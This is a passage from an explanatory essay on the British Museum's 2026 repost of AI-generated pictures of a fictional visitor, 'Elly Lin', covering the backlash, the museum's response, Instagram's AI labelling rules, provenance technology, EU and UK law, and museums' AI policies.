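The environmental complaint has the loosest connection to this post. Creative Bloq lists it among the standard criticisms of AI art, and the photographers' press release refers to the "vast carbon footprint" of data centres. None of the critics quoted in the coverage estimated the environmental impact of the museum's pictures.

The energy used to generate an image can be roughly estimated. O'Donnell and Crownhart (2025), in MIT Technology Review's *We did the math on AI's energy footprint*, reported that one version of Stable Diffusion, at a standard setting, used roughly 2,300 joules (0.6 watt-hours) to make a picture of about a million pixels. That figure includes an estimate for the parts of the computer other than the graphics chip. Doubling the number of noise-removing steps to improve quality raised it to about 4,400 joules (1.2 watt-hours). The choice of model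 matters more than the setting. Bertazzini and colleagues (2025) compared 17 image models in *The Hidden Cost of an Image* and found that energy use differed by a factor of up to 46 between them. Both sets of measurements cover models that anyone can download, and a closed commercial service may use more or less.

If Elly Lin's operator made twenty-five attempts at the higher quality for each of the four pictures in the museum's post, the hundred pictures would have used about 120 watt-hours, at 1.2 watt-hours each. That is roughly what a kettle uses to boil a litre of water. A generator that used ten times as much energy would need about as much as one run of a dishwasher. Teaching the model her face might add a similar amount. Photographing a visitor who was already in the gallery would have used less energy, so the critics are right that the AI pictures were more wasteful, but the difference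 is too small to matter.

Data centres as a whole used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption, and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that this would more than double by 2030. Image generation is only part of this total, which also includes language models, video and ordinary computing. Anyone worried about these numbers has good reason to press governments and technology companies about power stations and efficiency, but a museum's decision about four pictures makes no measurable difference to them.

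### The case against refusing AI altogether

Many critics want the British Museum to promise never to use generative AI, according to The Gaudie. Sarah Hromack, who runs a consultancy for cultural organisations, thinks such refusal has gone too far. She argues that to dismiss the technology outright is to "foreclose on a medium altogether", as people once did with video and the internet. She also thinks fear of AI slop, a disparaging name for careless, mass-produced AI material, has made the arts less willing to take the risks they depend on.

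Part of the argument is that the reaction is so fierce in art and fashion because both rely on the idea that value comes from human labour, whether in an artist's signature or a dressmaker's stitch. Gucci and Prada provoked similar anger with AI images within weeks of the museum's post, while Hermès hired the illustrator Linda Merad to make digital work that looked hand-drawn. Gucci's creative director, Demna, dismissed the criticism, which a fashion house can do because risk-taking is part of what it sells.

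None of this is a defence of Elly Lin. Hromack calls the museum's use of AI a mystery and "an embarrassing one at that", since a photographer could have taken the same pictures and anyone could have predicted the response. Hromack also grants that the economic and ecological situation is grim, and says that nobody is obliged to engage with the technology. Hromack objects to critics who condemn an artist's work because of the tool used to make it, and a marketing picture that merely imitates a snapshot has little claim to the same defence.

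The comparison with video is weak on consent. A video camera did not need to copy millions of other people's films before it could work, so early hostility to video involved no similar objection. An artist who uses a model trained on unlicensed pictures faces that objection however good the result is. The complaints about culture and authenticity depend instead on how someone uses the tool. Neither would have much force if a museum exhibited an artist's AI work, named the model and explained how the artist had used it.

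## February 2026: the museum's answer and how the story was retold

The British Museum gave its explanation to Artnet, which published its report on 2 February, six days after the post. PetaPixel quotes the museum as calling the content "user-generated", stating "We do not post AI-created images" and saying it removed the post because of "the potential sensitivity". The Gaudie quotes another sentence, in which a spokesperson mentioned "the increasing prevalence of AI in the sector" and said the museum was "in the process of creating guidelines on its use museum-wide". None of the reports mentions a longer statement, or one addressed to the followers who had seen the pictures.

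### The statement, claim by claim

The claim that the images were user-generated is fairly well supported. They had been on Elly Lin's account since October, and the museum's post carried the hashtag #YourMuseum. If The Gaudie is right about what that hashtag means, staff had classed the pictures as user-generated before anyone complained and did not invent the description later as an excuse.

The term "user-generated" describes only the pictures. Museum staff chose four of them, dropped the original caption, wrote a new one and published the result under the museum's name. People who objected to the post objected partly to those decisions, which the term doesn't address.

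The museum's statement "We do not post AI-created images" was plainly untrue on 27 January. It makes sense only as a rule or a habit, and it is hard to tell which the museum meant. If the museum already had a written rule, someone broke it, presumably by accident, and the museum did not explain how. If it had no written rule, which would fit with the fact that it was still drafting guidelines, the statement meant little more than that it did not usually post such images.

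The museum may not have known whether the claim was true of its other posts either. Followers caught the Elly Lin pictures largely because of the tags. A generated picture credited to an ordinary-looking account could easily have passed the same checks, and no report mentions the museum checking its earlier reposts.

The claim is also narrower than some people took it to be. The Gaudie writes that many were relieved to learn the museum was not creating AI content. But the museum had spoken only about posting images, not about how staff might use AI in research, translation or office work. It also said "do not" rather than "will not", so it did not rule out posting AI images in the future.

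The museum's explanation for the removal is harder to follow. It described the sensitivity as "potential", but people had already been complaining for hours. It also did not say what was sensitive, although the critics' complaints pointed to different remedies. The museum could commission more photographs to support photographers' jobs, or check its reposts more carefully to avoid passing off an invented woman as a visitor.

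The museum also gave two reasons for the removal, though one would have been enough. A rule against posting AI images would have required removing the pictures however anyone felt about them, whereas sensitivity alone might have allowed a generated picture that upset nobody to stay up. Hromack believes the museum gave in to the commenters because it wanted no more bad press after the scandal over thefts from its collection. The timing fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with a manager learning from the comments that the woman was artificial and enforcing a rule.

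The museum said it was writing guidelines because AI was spreading among museums. In the sentence that The Gaudie quotes, it did not mention its own post or say what the guidelines would allow. Guidelines on how staff use AI might not have prevented the post, because nobody at the museum is known to have used AI to make it. Staff shared pictures that someone else had generated. A rule about reposts would have helped, such as asking whoever supplies a picture whether they made it with AI.

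### What critics still wanted

Commenters had demanded an apology. In 2024 the museum apologised to anyone offended by the Roman army video, but no report quotes an apology for the AI-generated post.

Critics also wanted an explanation. Natalie Fear's column in Creative Bloq has the question "How did this get approved?" directly under its headline, and Hromack asked who the women in the pictures were. The museum has not named anyone who approved the post, and it had a good reason not to give a junior employee's name to an angry crowd. But it could have said, without identifying anyone, how many people looked at the pictures before they were posted, whether any of them opened the tagged accounts, and whether anyone had asked Elly Lin's operator for permission.

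The demand for a commitment never to use generative AI was much larger, and the museum's promise of guidelines on "its use" suggested that it expected to use the technology. A complete ban would be difficult to keep, since ordinary office and photo-editing software now includes generative features, and it would cover far more than what went wrong. A promise never to publish a generated picture of a visitor or an object as if it were a photograph would have dealt with the complaint about deception while barely restricting the museum.

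Steph Black also complained that the museum then unfollowed her on Instagram. Her word is the only evidence, and no report quotes a reply from the museum. An unfollow would not have stopped Black's followers from reading her posts. As a sign of displeasure, though, it could worry a PhD student in archaeology, because the museum is a possible employer and controls access to a collection that archaeologists study. Black called it a "threat", but an unfollow cannot establish that intention, since one member of staff could have done it without asking anyone.

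### How the story changed

The published accounts agree on the date and the removal but differ about what the museum did. In the Artnet report, Lawson-Tancred accurately described the museum as "posting images containing A.I.-generated content". Her headline referred more loosely to the museum's "A.I.-Generated Post", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the museum had generated the post. Two weeks later, a news digest for photographers published *British Museum Faces Backlash After Using AI-Generated Images* (Schonauer, 2026), which has "using" in the headline and "shared" in the text.

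Fear went further, calling the post a "promo" and ending by saying that people must hold brands accountable for "their AI slop advertising". Hromack's essay, written after these reports, moved furthest from the museum's account. Hromack writes that the museum "employ[ed]" generative AI through an agency, and does not mention that the museum had called the images user-generated or that they had been online since October.

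Smaller details also changed in the retelling. Hromack describes several women, although the pictures show the same invented woman in different clothes. Hromack also writes that the museum promised to "pause to consider how best to employ AI", but other reports quote the museum promising guidelines, with no mention of a pause.

"Promo" is defensible if it means only that the post was marketing, but misleading if it suggests a campaign that the museum planned and paid for, since the pictures and their October caption predate the museum's post. V8 Global also describes its work as building sales and marketing systems "rather than producing campaigns or creative deliverables", though it has made videos for at least one client.

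On this evidence, the museum republished, for its own publicity, pictures that someone else had made, and credited a company whose part in them is still unclear. There is no evidence that it hired V8 Global. The museum is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone could probably settle the question by requesting its correspondence with the company and any contract. No report mentions such a request.

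Both versions have since reached the academic literature. *Archaeology in the AI Era* (Kansa 2026), an essay in the journal *Internet Archaeology*, cites both Lawson-Tancred's report, in which the museum posted someone else's images, and Fear's column, in which it ran an AI promotion.

### Gucci, Prada and Meta

Gucci faced similar criticism four weeks after the museum did, and defended itself. On 23 February it began posting pictures to advertise Primavera, Demna's first runway show as its creative director. According to DesignRush's *Gucci's AI Ad Backlash*, the series opened with conventional images, including Michelangelo's *David* and a pair of loafers. Four pictures captioned "Created with AI" followed, including one of a woman in a fur coat in a restaurant and one of a sports car that some users compared to the video game *Grand Theft Auto*.

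The caption did not prevent complaints. City AM's *Gucci sparks backlash with AI-generated ads ahead of fashion week* reports that followers asked how AI-generated pictures fitted a brand that sells itself on craftsmanship. Outlook Luxe's *Gucci Sparks Backlash After Using AI Models For Milan Fashion Week Campaign* (2026) reports that most of the reaction was critical, but some people praised the experiment. Gucci had not hidden what the pictures were, so the argument was about whether it should have made them.

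Demna told CNN Style, in remarks quoted by Hromack, that AI offers "a quick idea or visualization of something", so there was no reason not to use it. He compared the critics to retailers who refused to sell online in 2008 because they thought it beneath them. But designers make quick visualisations in the studio, and Gucci had published these pictures as advertising. Still, Demna took responsibility for a decision and explained his reasons, which gave critics much more to argue with than the museum did.

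Gucci's later publicity was more traditional. In August, Michal Chelbin photographed ten people, including Kate Moss and Tom Brady, for the Primavera collection's campaign (LeBlanc, *Gucci’s Primavera Campaign Is Sexy, Intimate & A-List Packed*, 2026). By then some companies were advertising that they avoided AI. Il Post's *Ora sottolineare che qualcosa non è fatto con l'AI è una mossa* (2026) reports that luxury brands in particular had begun to do so because of growing hostility to the technology. Gucci may have been responding to that mood, or it may simply have wanted famous faces, as fashion houses usually do.

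Prada's case is less well documented. Hromack reports that its spring/summer campaign drew a backlash in March because human models posed beside AI-generated creatures, but mentions no reply from the company. The artist Jordan Wolfson conceived the campaign, so critics knew whose idea the creatures were, and nobody was likely to mistake them for real photographs. Hromack found the result fascinating for its "utter strangeness", a defence that can't be made for a picture whose effect depends on looking ordinary.

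In July, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, withdrew a feature of Muse Image, an image generator it had launched that week, after a few days of protest. The feature let people mention a public Instagram account in a request so that the generator would use the account as a reference for a new picture. The setting that allowed this was on by default (Kotzer, 2026, *Meta Removes Latest AI Integration On Instagram Following SAG-AFTRA Backlash*). SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said that anything less than a "clear and conspicuous" opt-in would be unacceptable.

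On 10 July Meta announced that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. According to *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026), Meta published this as an update to the original launch announcement and explained what it had intended. Kotzer calls the response an apology, though the sentence he quotes does not contain one. He also points out that Meta kept Muse Image and withdrew only the link to people's accounts.

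That was a limited concession, but Meta did change what people had complained about. The museum's equivalent would have been a new check on reposts. Meta's concession did not restore trust for long, if at all. IBTimes UK's *Artists Flee Instagram and Facebook in AI Theft Revolt* (2026) reports that in late November artists were still leaving both platforms because they feared AI copies of their work.

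### What the deletion achieved

Taking the post down did some good. New visitors to the museum's account could no longer mistake Elly Lin for a real person, and the account no longer linked to a caption defending the museum's collecting. Leaving the pictures up would also have contradicted a statement that the museum does not post such images.

The deletion was less effective at ending the argument. Cultureel Persbureau calls the museum's response defensive and judges that the removal ended the immediate controversy but not the wider discussion. Even the immediate controversy took a while to fade, since people were still complaining under the museum's other posts on 4 February, eight days later. The deletion did not keep the story out of the press either, since the articles came afterwards, though there might have been more of them if the pictures had stayed up.

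The Denver Art Museum dealt with a similar complaint more openly. It had put a ChatGPT illustration on the label for a Tibetan collar, with a line naming the software and the date. After visitors objected, the museum removed the picture, and its spokesperson, Andy Sinclair, explained at length why staff had made it. Westword's *The Denver Art Museum Displayed an AI-Generated Label, Then Took It Down* reports that, according to Sinclair, no other label in the galleries had an AI image and an internal committee was considering future use. This did not satisfy everyone. When Westword asked whether a human artist could have drawn the illustration, Sinclair repeated an earlier answer about a one-time experiment almost word for word. Still, the museum had made clear who made the picture and why, and readers could see which question Sinclair had avoided.

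The British Museum's deletion of the post did not inform people who had seen the pictures on 27 January, taken the woman for a real visitor and never read the coverage. Meta, by contrast, added its correction to the original announcement. A short post from the museum saying that the woman was AI-generated would have reached many of the followers whom the original had misled.

Deletion also removed the public record of the museum's own post, including the comments and any AI label, so later writers had to work from screenshots, Lin's account and one another's articles. The phrase "user-generated" had been available since 2 February, but Fear and Hromack still described something closer to an advertising campaign, so a brief explanation was evidently easy to overlook. If the museum paid nobody for the pictures, saying so in one sentence would have contradicted the later claim that it employed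 an agency.

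## Labels on AI images: how Instagram's work and how viewers react

Followers worked out that Elly Lin was AI-generated mostly from the two accounts the museum had tagged. Instagram has put AI labels on posts since 2024 so that people don't have to work this out themselves. But in January 2026 its rules did not require a label on a still picture, and the software that adds labels automatically misses many AI-generated images.

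People need labels because they are only somewhat better than chance at spotting AI-generated images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's online quiz, in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### How a picture gets a label

The simplest way to label an AI image on Instagram is for the person posting it to switch on an AI label before publishing. This works only if they know the picture is AI-generated and are willing to admit it. An operator who gains from followers believing a character is a real woman has a reason to leave the label off.

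Instagram also looks for signals that image software leaves in the file. According to a Meta help page from early 2026, a post gets an "AI info" label if a signal shows that AI created the picture. If the signal shows only that AI modified the picture, viewers have to look in a menu for that information.

In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on anything with an AI tag, including photographs with one small software edit. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) recounts the outcry from photographers that led Meta to make that distinction. The compromise is fair to photographers, but if Lin's operator used an editing tool to add her to a real photograph of a gallery, the file might have counted as modified, and followers would have seen no label on the post itself.

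The most basic signal that a picture is AI-generated is a line of text in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with the picture, such as the date and the camera. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, defines this tag, and anyone can delete it with free software.

Content credentials, which follow an industry standard called C2PA, are harder to fake. The generator writes a list of statements about the picture, for example that an AI model created it. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can later use software to check the signature, recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, nobody has changed the picture or the statements since the signing.

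However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip out credentials. A screenshot is a new file that records only the colours on the screen, so it loses anything attached to the original. Credentials therefore provide evidence only when they are present. IPTC has called on platforms to stop stripping metadata from pictures. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that even an intact credential records a file's history and does not prove that the scene took place.

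An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Typically, one neural network changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and another learns to recognise the pattern even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. Google DeepMind describes its version, SynthID, in *SynthID-Image* (2025). Watermarks survive more changes than content credentials, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), but a determined person can forge one by adding it to a genuine photograph. A watermark also helps only if the platform has a detector for it.

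*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) shows that AI tools mark their images unevenly. Its researchers generated files with popular tools and inspected them before uploading them to social media. Pictures from Meta, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, CapCut and Runway all had a metadata signal. Google's detector found a SynthID watermark in those from Gemini, ChatGPT and Runway, but not in the other three. A screenshot of the Grok picture would probably have had no marker that Instagram could read.

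Software can also try to identify AI images from the picture alone, without a tag or watermark, but even small error rates lead to many mistakes at this scale. Suppose that 5% of pictures are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of real photographs. Out of 10,000 pictures, it would flag 450 generated ones and 95 real ones, so about one flagged picture in six would be real. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026), Meta says on its policy page that its detection depends on the two metadata standards. That should limit false alarms, but a picture without metadata can go undetected. *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale* (Hilbert, Greene and colleagues, 2025) says that Meta also used known invisible watermarks, and lists fragile metadata and imperfect watermarks among the company's main difficulties.

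Few people interact with Instagram's AI labels. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed the labels more than a trillion times, and users tapped them or took some other action a little over 60 million times, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). That is about six actions for every 100,000 displays. People can read a label without tapping it, but the figures suggest that almost nobody sees details placed in a menu.

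### From the generator to the museum's account

Nobody has reported which software produced Elly Lin, or whether the museum's post had a label. But a picture like hers normally passes through several stages, and a label can be lost in most of them.

A commercial generator would probably have put a metadata tag in the file, and perhaps a watermark. Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer can usually turn this marking off. Cropping the picture or correcting its colours can also remove the tag, because some editing programs don't keep it when they save the file.

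In October 2025 the operator uploaded the pictures to Lin's account. If they still carried a signal, Instagram could have labelled the post automatically. Otherwise, the operator would have had to disclose the use of AI for the post to be labelled.

The museum then published the pictures as a new post with a new caption, so it needed its own copies. If the operator emailed the original files, the signals that trigger a label may have come with them. If staff took screenshots or saved the pictures from Instagram, the metadata was probably lost, and only a watermark could have triggered a label.

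A label on Lin's post might not have helped either, because it belonged to the post, not the picture file. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, had recommended that Meta label every identical copy of altered media. But Meta's help page mentions only signals in the file and declarations by users, not copying labels between posts.

The museum's staff could have added a label by hand, but only if they knew the woman was AI-generated. Asking the operator would have been the most dependable check because it would have worked even if a screenshot had removed the image's metadata, although the operator could have lied.

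### Meta's rules in January and December 2026

Meta required a label on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but according to its help page the requirement "does not apply to images". A 2024 Instagram help page had the same exception. So neither Lin's operator nor the museum would have broken this rule by posting the pictures without a label.

In March the Oversight Board told Meta to do more to help users distinguish real material from fake, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. In May, Net Influencer reported, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" account label for people who regularly used AI. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* observed that a company serious about building trust could have made the label compulsory.

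On 31 August, Instagram changed the label's name to "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit recommendations of accounts that featured an AI-generated person without saying so, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports the company's explanation that people dislike following a profile that seems human, "only to find out later" that it isn't.

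On 2 December Meta extended its labelling rule to photorealistic still images. A picture now needs a label if someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo". Minor edits such as background blur are exempt, and so are cartoons and other clearly stylised work.

EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that if Meta detects an unlabelled picture of this kind, it can stop recommending the post in places such as Instagram's Explore section, although followers may still see it. Accounts that repeatedly post such pictures without labels can lose recommendations altogether. The person who posted the picture can restore its reach by adding a label or appealing successfully. Instagram also warns people before they publish if it finds AI signals in their files, according to Sunnetci's *Instagram to stop recommending realistic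 AI-generated posts without labels* (2026).

Enforcement is the policy's obvious weakness. Instagram concedes that its "systems may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, because its platforms are already full of fake veterans and faith healers. The policy also relies largely on metadata, so it will catch careless people more often than deceptive ones.

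Some other platforms restrict AI material even if its maker discloses it. Gamble reports in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles* that Snapchat, for example, no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight section. Instagram says that an AI label does not in itself reduce a post's reach.

Puri (2026) notes in *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* that virtual influencers could become less visible under the December rule. The risk is greatest for small accounts that hide that they are artificial, since they depend on recommendations to reach strangers. Famous, openly artificial characters such as Lil Miquela are at much less risk. The rule may also make a repost by an institution more valuable to a small operator, because the repost reaches the institution's followers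 without relying on recommendations.

### Whether the new rules would have affected the museum's post

Under the December rule, the museum's four pictures would almost certainly have needed a label, but the penalty would have changed little. Meta would have had to detect the pictures within the six or so hours they were online. It would then have stopped recommending them to people who didn't follow the museum, but followers could still have seen them. A single unlabelled post would not have put the museum's account at risk.

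The warning before publication would have been more useful, because if the files still contained AI signals, whoever was preparing the post would have learned of them in time to reconsider. But if that person had taken screenshots, there would probably have been no warning.

The profile label might have helped even then, because it does not depend on the picture files. If Lin's account had displayed one, staff who opened it to check the credit would have seen that she was AI-generated. Instagram did not offer the label until months after the museum's post.

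### EU law and British advertising rules

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides an image generator must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. A person or organisation that uses the generator must tell viewers if the result is a "deep fake". The Act defines this as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic.

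Pictures of Elly Lin at the British Museum could well count as deep fakes, because the museum is an existing place and its sculptures are existing objects. Lin herself does not resemble any existing person, as far as anyone knows. The Act has a lighter requirement for evidently artistic or fictional work, but that would be hard to claim for pictures that look like a visitor's snapshots.

These duties did not apply in January 2026, because Article 50 took effect on 2 August. An amendment the EU adopted that summer delayed other parts of the Act but left the duty to tell viewers in place. It also gave companies whose generators were already on the market a few extra months to add machine-readable marks.

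Even now, the Act might not cover the museum. Britain is outside the EU, although the Act can apply to people elsewhere if the output of their AI systems is used in the EU. More importantly, the duty to tell viewers falls on whoever used the generator, in this case Lin's operator. Sharing a finished picture probably does not count as using the generator, so an institution that reposts one would not have this duty.

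The European Commission has also backed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta agreed in July to sign it, but Reinisch (2026), its head of public policy in Europe, warned in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people". Meta has its own reasons to want fewer labels, but the worry is reasonable because people rarely tap the ones they see. A study for the European Commission (2026) assesses signed credentials, plain metadata, watermarks and detection against the Act's requirements, and discusses using several of them in layers.

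Britain has no general rule that an advertisement must disclose the use of AI. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's regulator, applies a code that forbids misleading advertising however it is made. The code can cover an organisation's own social media posts, including other people's pictures that it adopts for its marketing. Calling the Elly Lin pictures user-generated would therefore not have exempted them from the code.

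A complaint would probably still have failed. The regulator would have had to decide that the post was advertising, and then that a fake visitor was likely to mislead people in a way that mattered to their decisions. The caption only recommended taking a closer look, and the museum's permanent collection is free.

The tag for V8 Global could have raised a problem unrelated to AI. British rules require people to disclose paid promotion, including when the payment is in kind. If the company had supplied free pictures in return for the tag, the post might have needed a notice, but nobody has shown that there was such a deal.

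### What an AI label does to trust

Most people say they want labels. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults, and 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people. About half had little or no confidence that they could tell. Getty Images asked about pictures alone in *Building Trust in the Age of AI* (2024), and almost 90% of respondents wanted to know if an image was AI-generated. Getty sells photographs, so it has a commercial interest in that result, but Pew has no such interest and got a similar one.

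*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) reports two experiments, with 7,579 Americans, that tested labels on social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but those that said only that the content was AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

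That is a good result for a label on a false claim. But the Elly Lin post hardly made a claim, beyond implying that she had visited the museum. A label would have corrected that impression, but on this evidence it might not have stopped people from liking or sharing the pictures.

Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". People assumed AI had done all the work, so explaining that a human was involved would presumably soften the reaction. A museum that used AI to clean up the background of a real photograph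 would have reason to say exactly what the AI did.

People lose trust in the person responsible for the material as well as in the material itself. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people consistently trusted someone who admitted using AI less than someone who admitted nothing. Trust fell by about 16% for a professor marking work and 20% for a designer, and it fell whether the admission was voluntary or compulsory. In the last experiment, it fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

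In these experiments, participants judged strangers in short written scenarios, mostly about work. A national museum has a reputation built over centuries, which might protect it when it admits to using AI once, or might make people expect more of it. Still, the reactions to labelled pictures in 2026 were consistent with the experiments. Gucci and the Denver Art Museum both disclosed their use of AI and drew complaints anyway.

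### How people respond to virtual influencers

Trust is also a problem for characters that everyone knows are artificial. In four studies summarised by Audrezet and colleagues, Kobuszewski Volles and colleagues found that a virtual influencer's uniqueness could help make up for its being trusted less than a human influencer, especially among people who identified strongly with the character.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. In an experiment by Belanche and colleagues, described in the same article, participants were about equally willing to follow recommendations from virtual and human influencers. Participants found virtual influencers more useful for practical products but identified more with human ones, which gave humans an advantage for products bought for pleasure. A museum visit is closer to a purchase for pleasure, so a real visitor was probably the better choice for the museum's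 purposes too.

*Do Virtual Influencers Really Persuade?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pooled 48 studies and found significant differences between how people respond to virtual and human influencers. The studies covered attitudes to the influencer and the brand, opinions of the message and the intention to buy. The pooled result is more reliable than any one experiment, but it averages over very different characters, from realistic women to cartoon animals.

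In two online experiments reported in *From Pixels to Persuasion*, Looi and Kim (2025) found that people thought more human-like characters were more authentic and credible. Perceived authenticity made people more inclined to buy and to engage with posts, but perceived credibility did not. Audrezet and colleagues describe four experiments in which Franke and Groeppel-Klein found that people trusted human-like characters more than cartoon-like ones but considered them less novel.

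These findings give operators a reason to make characters as lifelike as possible, and lifelike characters are also the easiest to pass off as real people. The findings do not show how followers feel after learning that a character is not a real person, as Elly Lin's followers did.

Audrezet and colleagues also summarise experiments by Zhao and colleagues that are a little more relevant. People were more forgiving when a virtual influencer was responsible for poor service than when a human was. They saw the character as having less of a mind and therefore less responsibility. Someone still has to take the blame, and in January most of the anger was directed at the museum, which had chosen to publish the pictures.

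### Labelling or being found out

An organisation that cares only about its reputation can work out when to stay silent about using AI. Suppose it would lose an amount of trust D by admitting the use and a larger amount E if someone else exposed it, and that the chance of exposure is p. By staying silent, it would lose p × E on average, which is less than D as long as p is below D/E. For example, if exposure would lose it twice as much trust as an admission, it would lose less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below half.

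That chance may be small for an unknown fashion account, but it was close to a certainty for the British Museum, which had a large and partly expert audience and had tagged the accounts that revealed the pictures as AI-generated. If staff knew that the woman was artificial, keeping quiet was misleading and not worth the risk. If they did not know, they took the same risk unknowingly.

Under Meta's December rule, operators who don't disclose their use of AI lose reach as well as trust, while labelled posts keep their reach. This should persuade some operators to disclose it, particularly those who depend on recommendations. It will have less influence on a large institution, whose posts reach many people through its followers.

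The calculation also leaves out the viewers, who are deceived for as long as they don't know the image is AI-generated. That is a reason to label AI images even when nobody is likely to find out, and it is a stronger reason for a public museum than for a company selling handbags.

A label on the Elly Lin post disclosing that she did not exist would have removed the reason for showing her among real visitors. A designer who admits to using AI may lose some trust but still saves time. The museum would have gained almost nothing in return, because it already had plenty of real visitors' pictures to choose from.

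## February to December 2026: museums write rules for AI

In February the British Museum said that it was writing museum-wide guidelines on AI. No published version had come to light by early December.

The British Museum's *Report and Accounts for the Year Ended 31 March 2026* (2026) covers the period in which staff posted and deleted the Elly Lin pictures. The director, Nicholas Cullinan, signed it in July. Its account of the year's work, governance statement and table of major risks do not mention AI. The table lists "loss of public trust" as a risk, along with a public perception that the museum has responded inadequately to an incident. The remedies include consistent communication and regular testing of the museum's core messages.

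This is only weak evidence that the guidelines don't exist. Annual reports leave out most internal rules, and the museum had bigger news, including the coming loan of the Bayeux Tapestry. The museum also keeps some procedures, such as the one for whistleblowers, on its staff intranet, and the AI guidelines may be there too. If so, they could already be preventing mistakes. But the people who complained in January can't tell whether the guidelines cover reposts or only staff's own use of AI. A freedom of information request would probably settle the matter.

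The museum could have started from the Arts Marketing Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Example AI Policy* (2024), a template that British cultural organisations can adapt. Its second version came out more than a year before the post. Rules for about a thousand employees, from conservators to shop staff, take time to agree, but a short rule for the social media team would have taken much less time, and the museum could have published it first.

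### How many museums have rules

Many other museums have no rules either. In September, UNESCO and the International Council of Museums (ICOM) published their first global survey of AI in museums. More than 400 museums in 90 countries took part, according to blooloop's *Museums embracing AI without policies to guide its use, UNESCO-ICOM survey finds* (2026). Of those museums, 57% were using AI, 55% had no internal policy, strategy or guidelines on it, and 17% trained their staff.

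These percentages don't establish the headline's suggestion that the museums using AI are the ones without rules. Because 57% and 55% add up to 112%, at least 12% of the museums must both use AI and lack rules, but the share could be as high as 55%. It would be about 31% if using AI and having rules were unrelated, and it may well be lower, since a museum that doesn't use AI has less reason to write rules about it.

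At least 40% of the museums surveyed use AI without training any staff. This minimum assumes that every museum that trains its staff also uses AI.

Communication, which includes social media, was one of the most common uses of AI, at 62%, behind administration at 70%. These are presumably percentages of the museums that use AI, since only 57% of those surveyed do. If so, about 35% of all the museums surveyed use AI for communication. The survey also found that individual staff often led the use of AI or were just experimenting with it, so many decisions about AI probably rest with whoever is doing the task.

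The sample can't show how common any of this is among the world's museums. ICOM (2026) invited institutions of every type and size to complete an online questionnaire between May and July, and museums chose whether to take part. Those already interested in AI were more likely to respond, which probably inflates the share using it and may also inflate the share with a policy. The survey averaged between four and five museums per country, far too few to draw conclusions about Britain.

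Arts organisations more broadly seem to be in a similar position. International Arts Manager's *Arts organisations using AI more but struggling to move beyond individual experimentation* reports on another survey, in which 29% had a formal AI policy, up from 14% in 2025. But 91% offered no structured training, and 78% had no person or team responsible for AI, which would leave a social media officer with doubts about a picture no designated person to ask.

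A survey of how museums use AI can also miss the British Museum's problem. The Museums Association's *New global research to explore museums' use of AI* (2026) describes the UNESCO-ICOM questions, which covered the tools museums use, the departments that use them and any measurable improvements. A museum whose staff never use an image generator could truthfully answer that it doesn't use AI and still repost an AI-generated image of a visitor. A research project advertised by ICOM UK may be more likely to pick this up, because its questionnaire for museum professionals is specifically about AI in social media and interviews will follow.

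### Guidance from professional bodies

ICOM has also revised its code of ethics. Its director general, Medea Ekner, told blooloop that the code now explicitly addresses digital technologies. A code for museums everywhere has to be general, so each museum will still need to decide what a caption must disclose.

More detailed help may come from the Museums Association, the UK's professional body for museums. Its *AI and Ethics Expert Working Group* introduces eleven people who will produce resources and guidance on ethical decisions about AI. They include collections managers, a specialist in intellectual property law and a digital curator from the British Library. None of their biographies describes a current job running a museum's social media, which is a gap given how little review museums' posts get.

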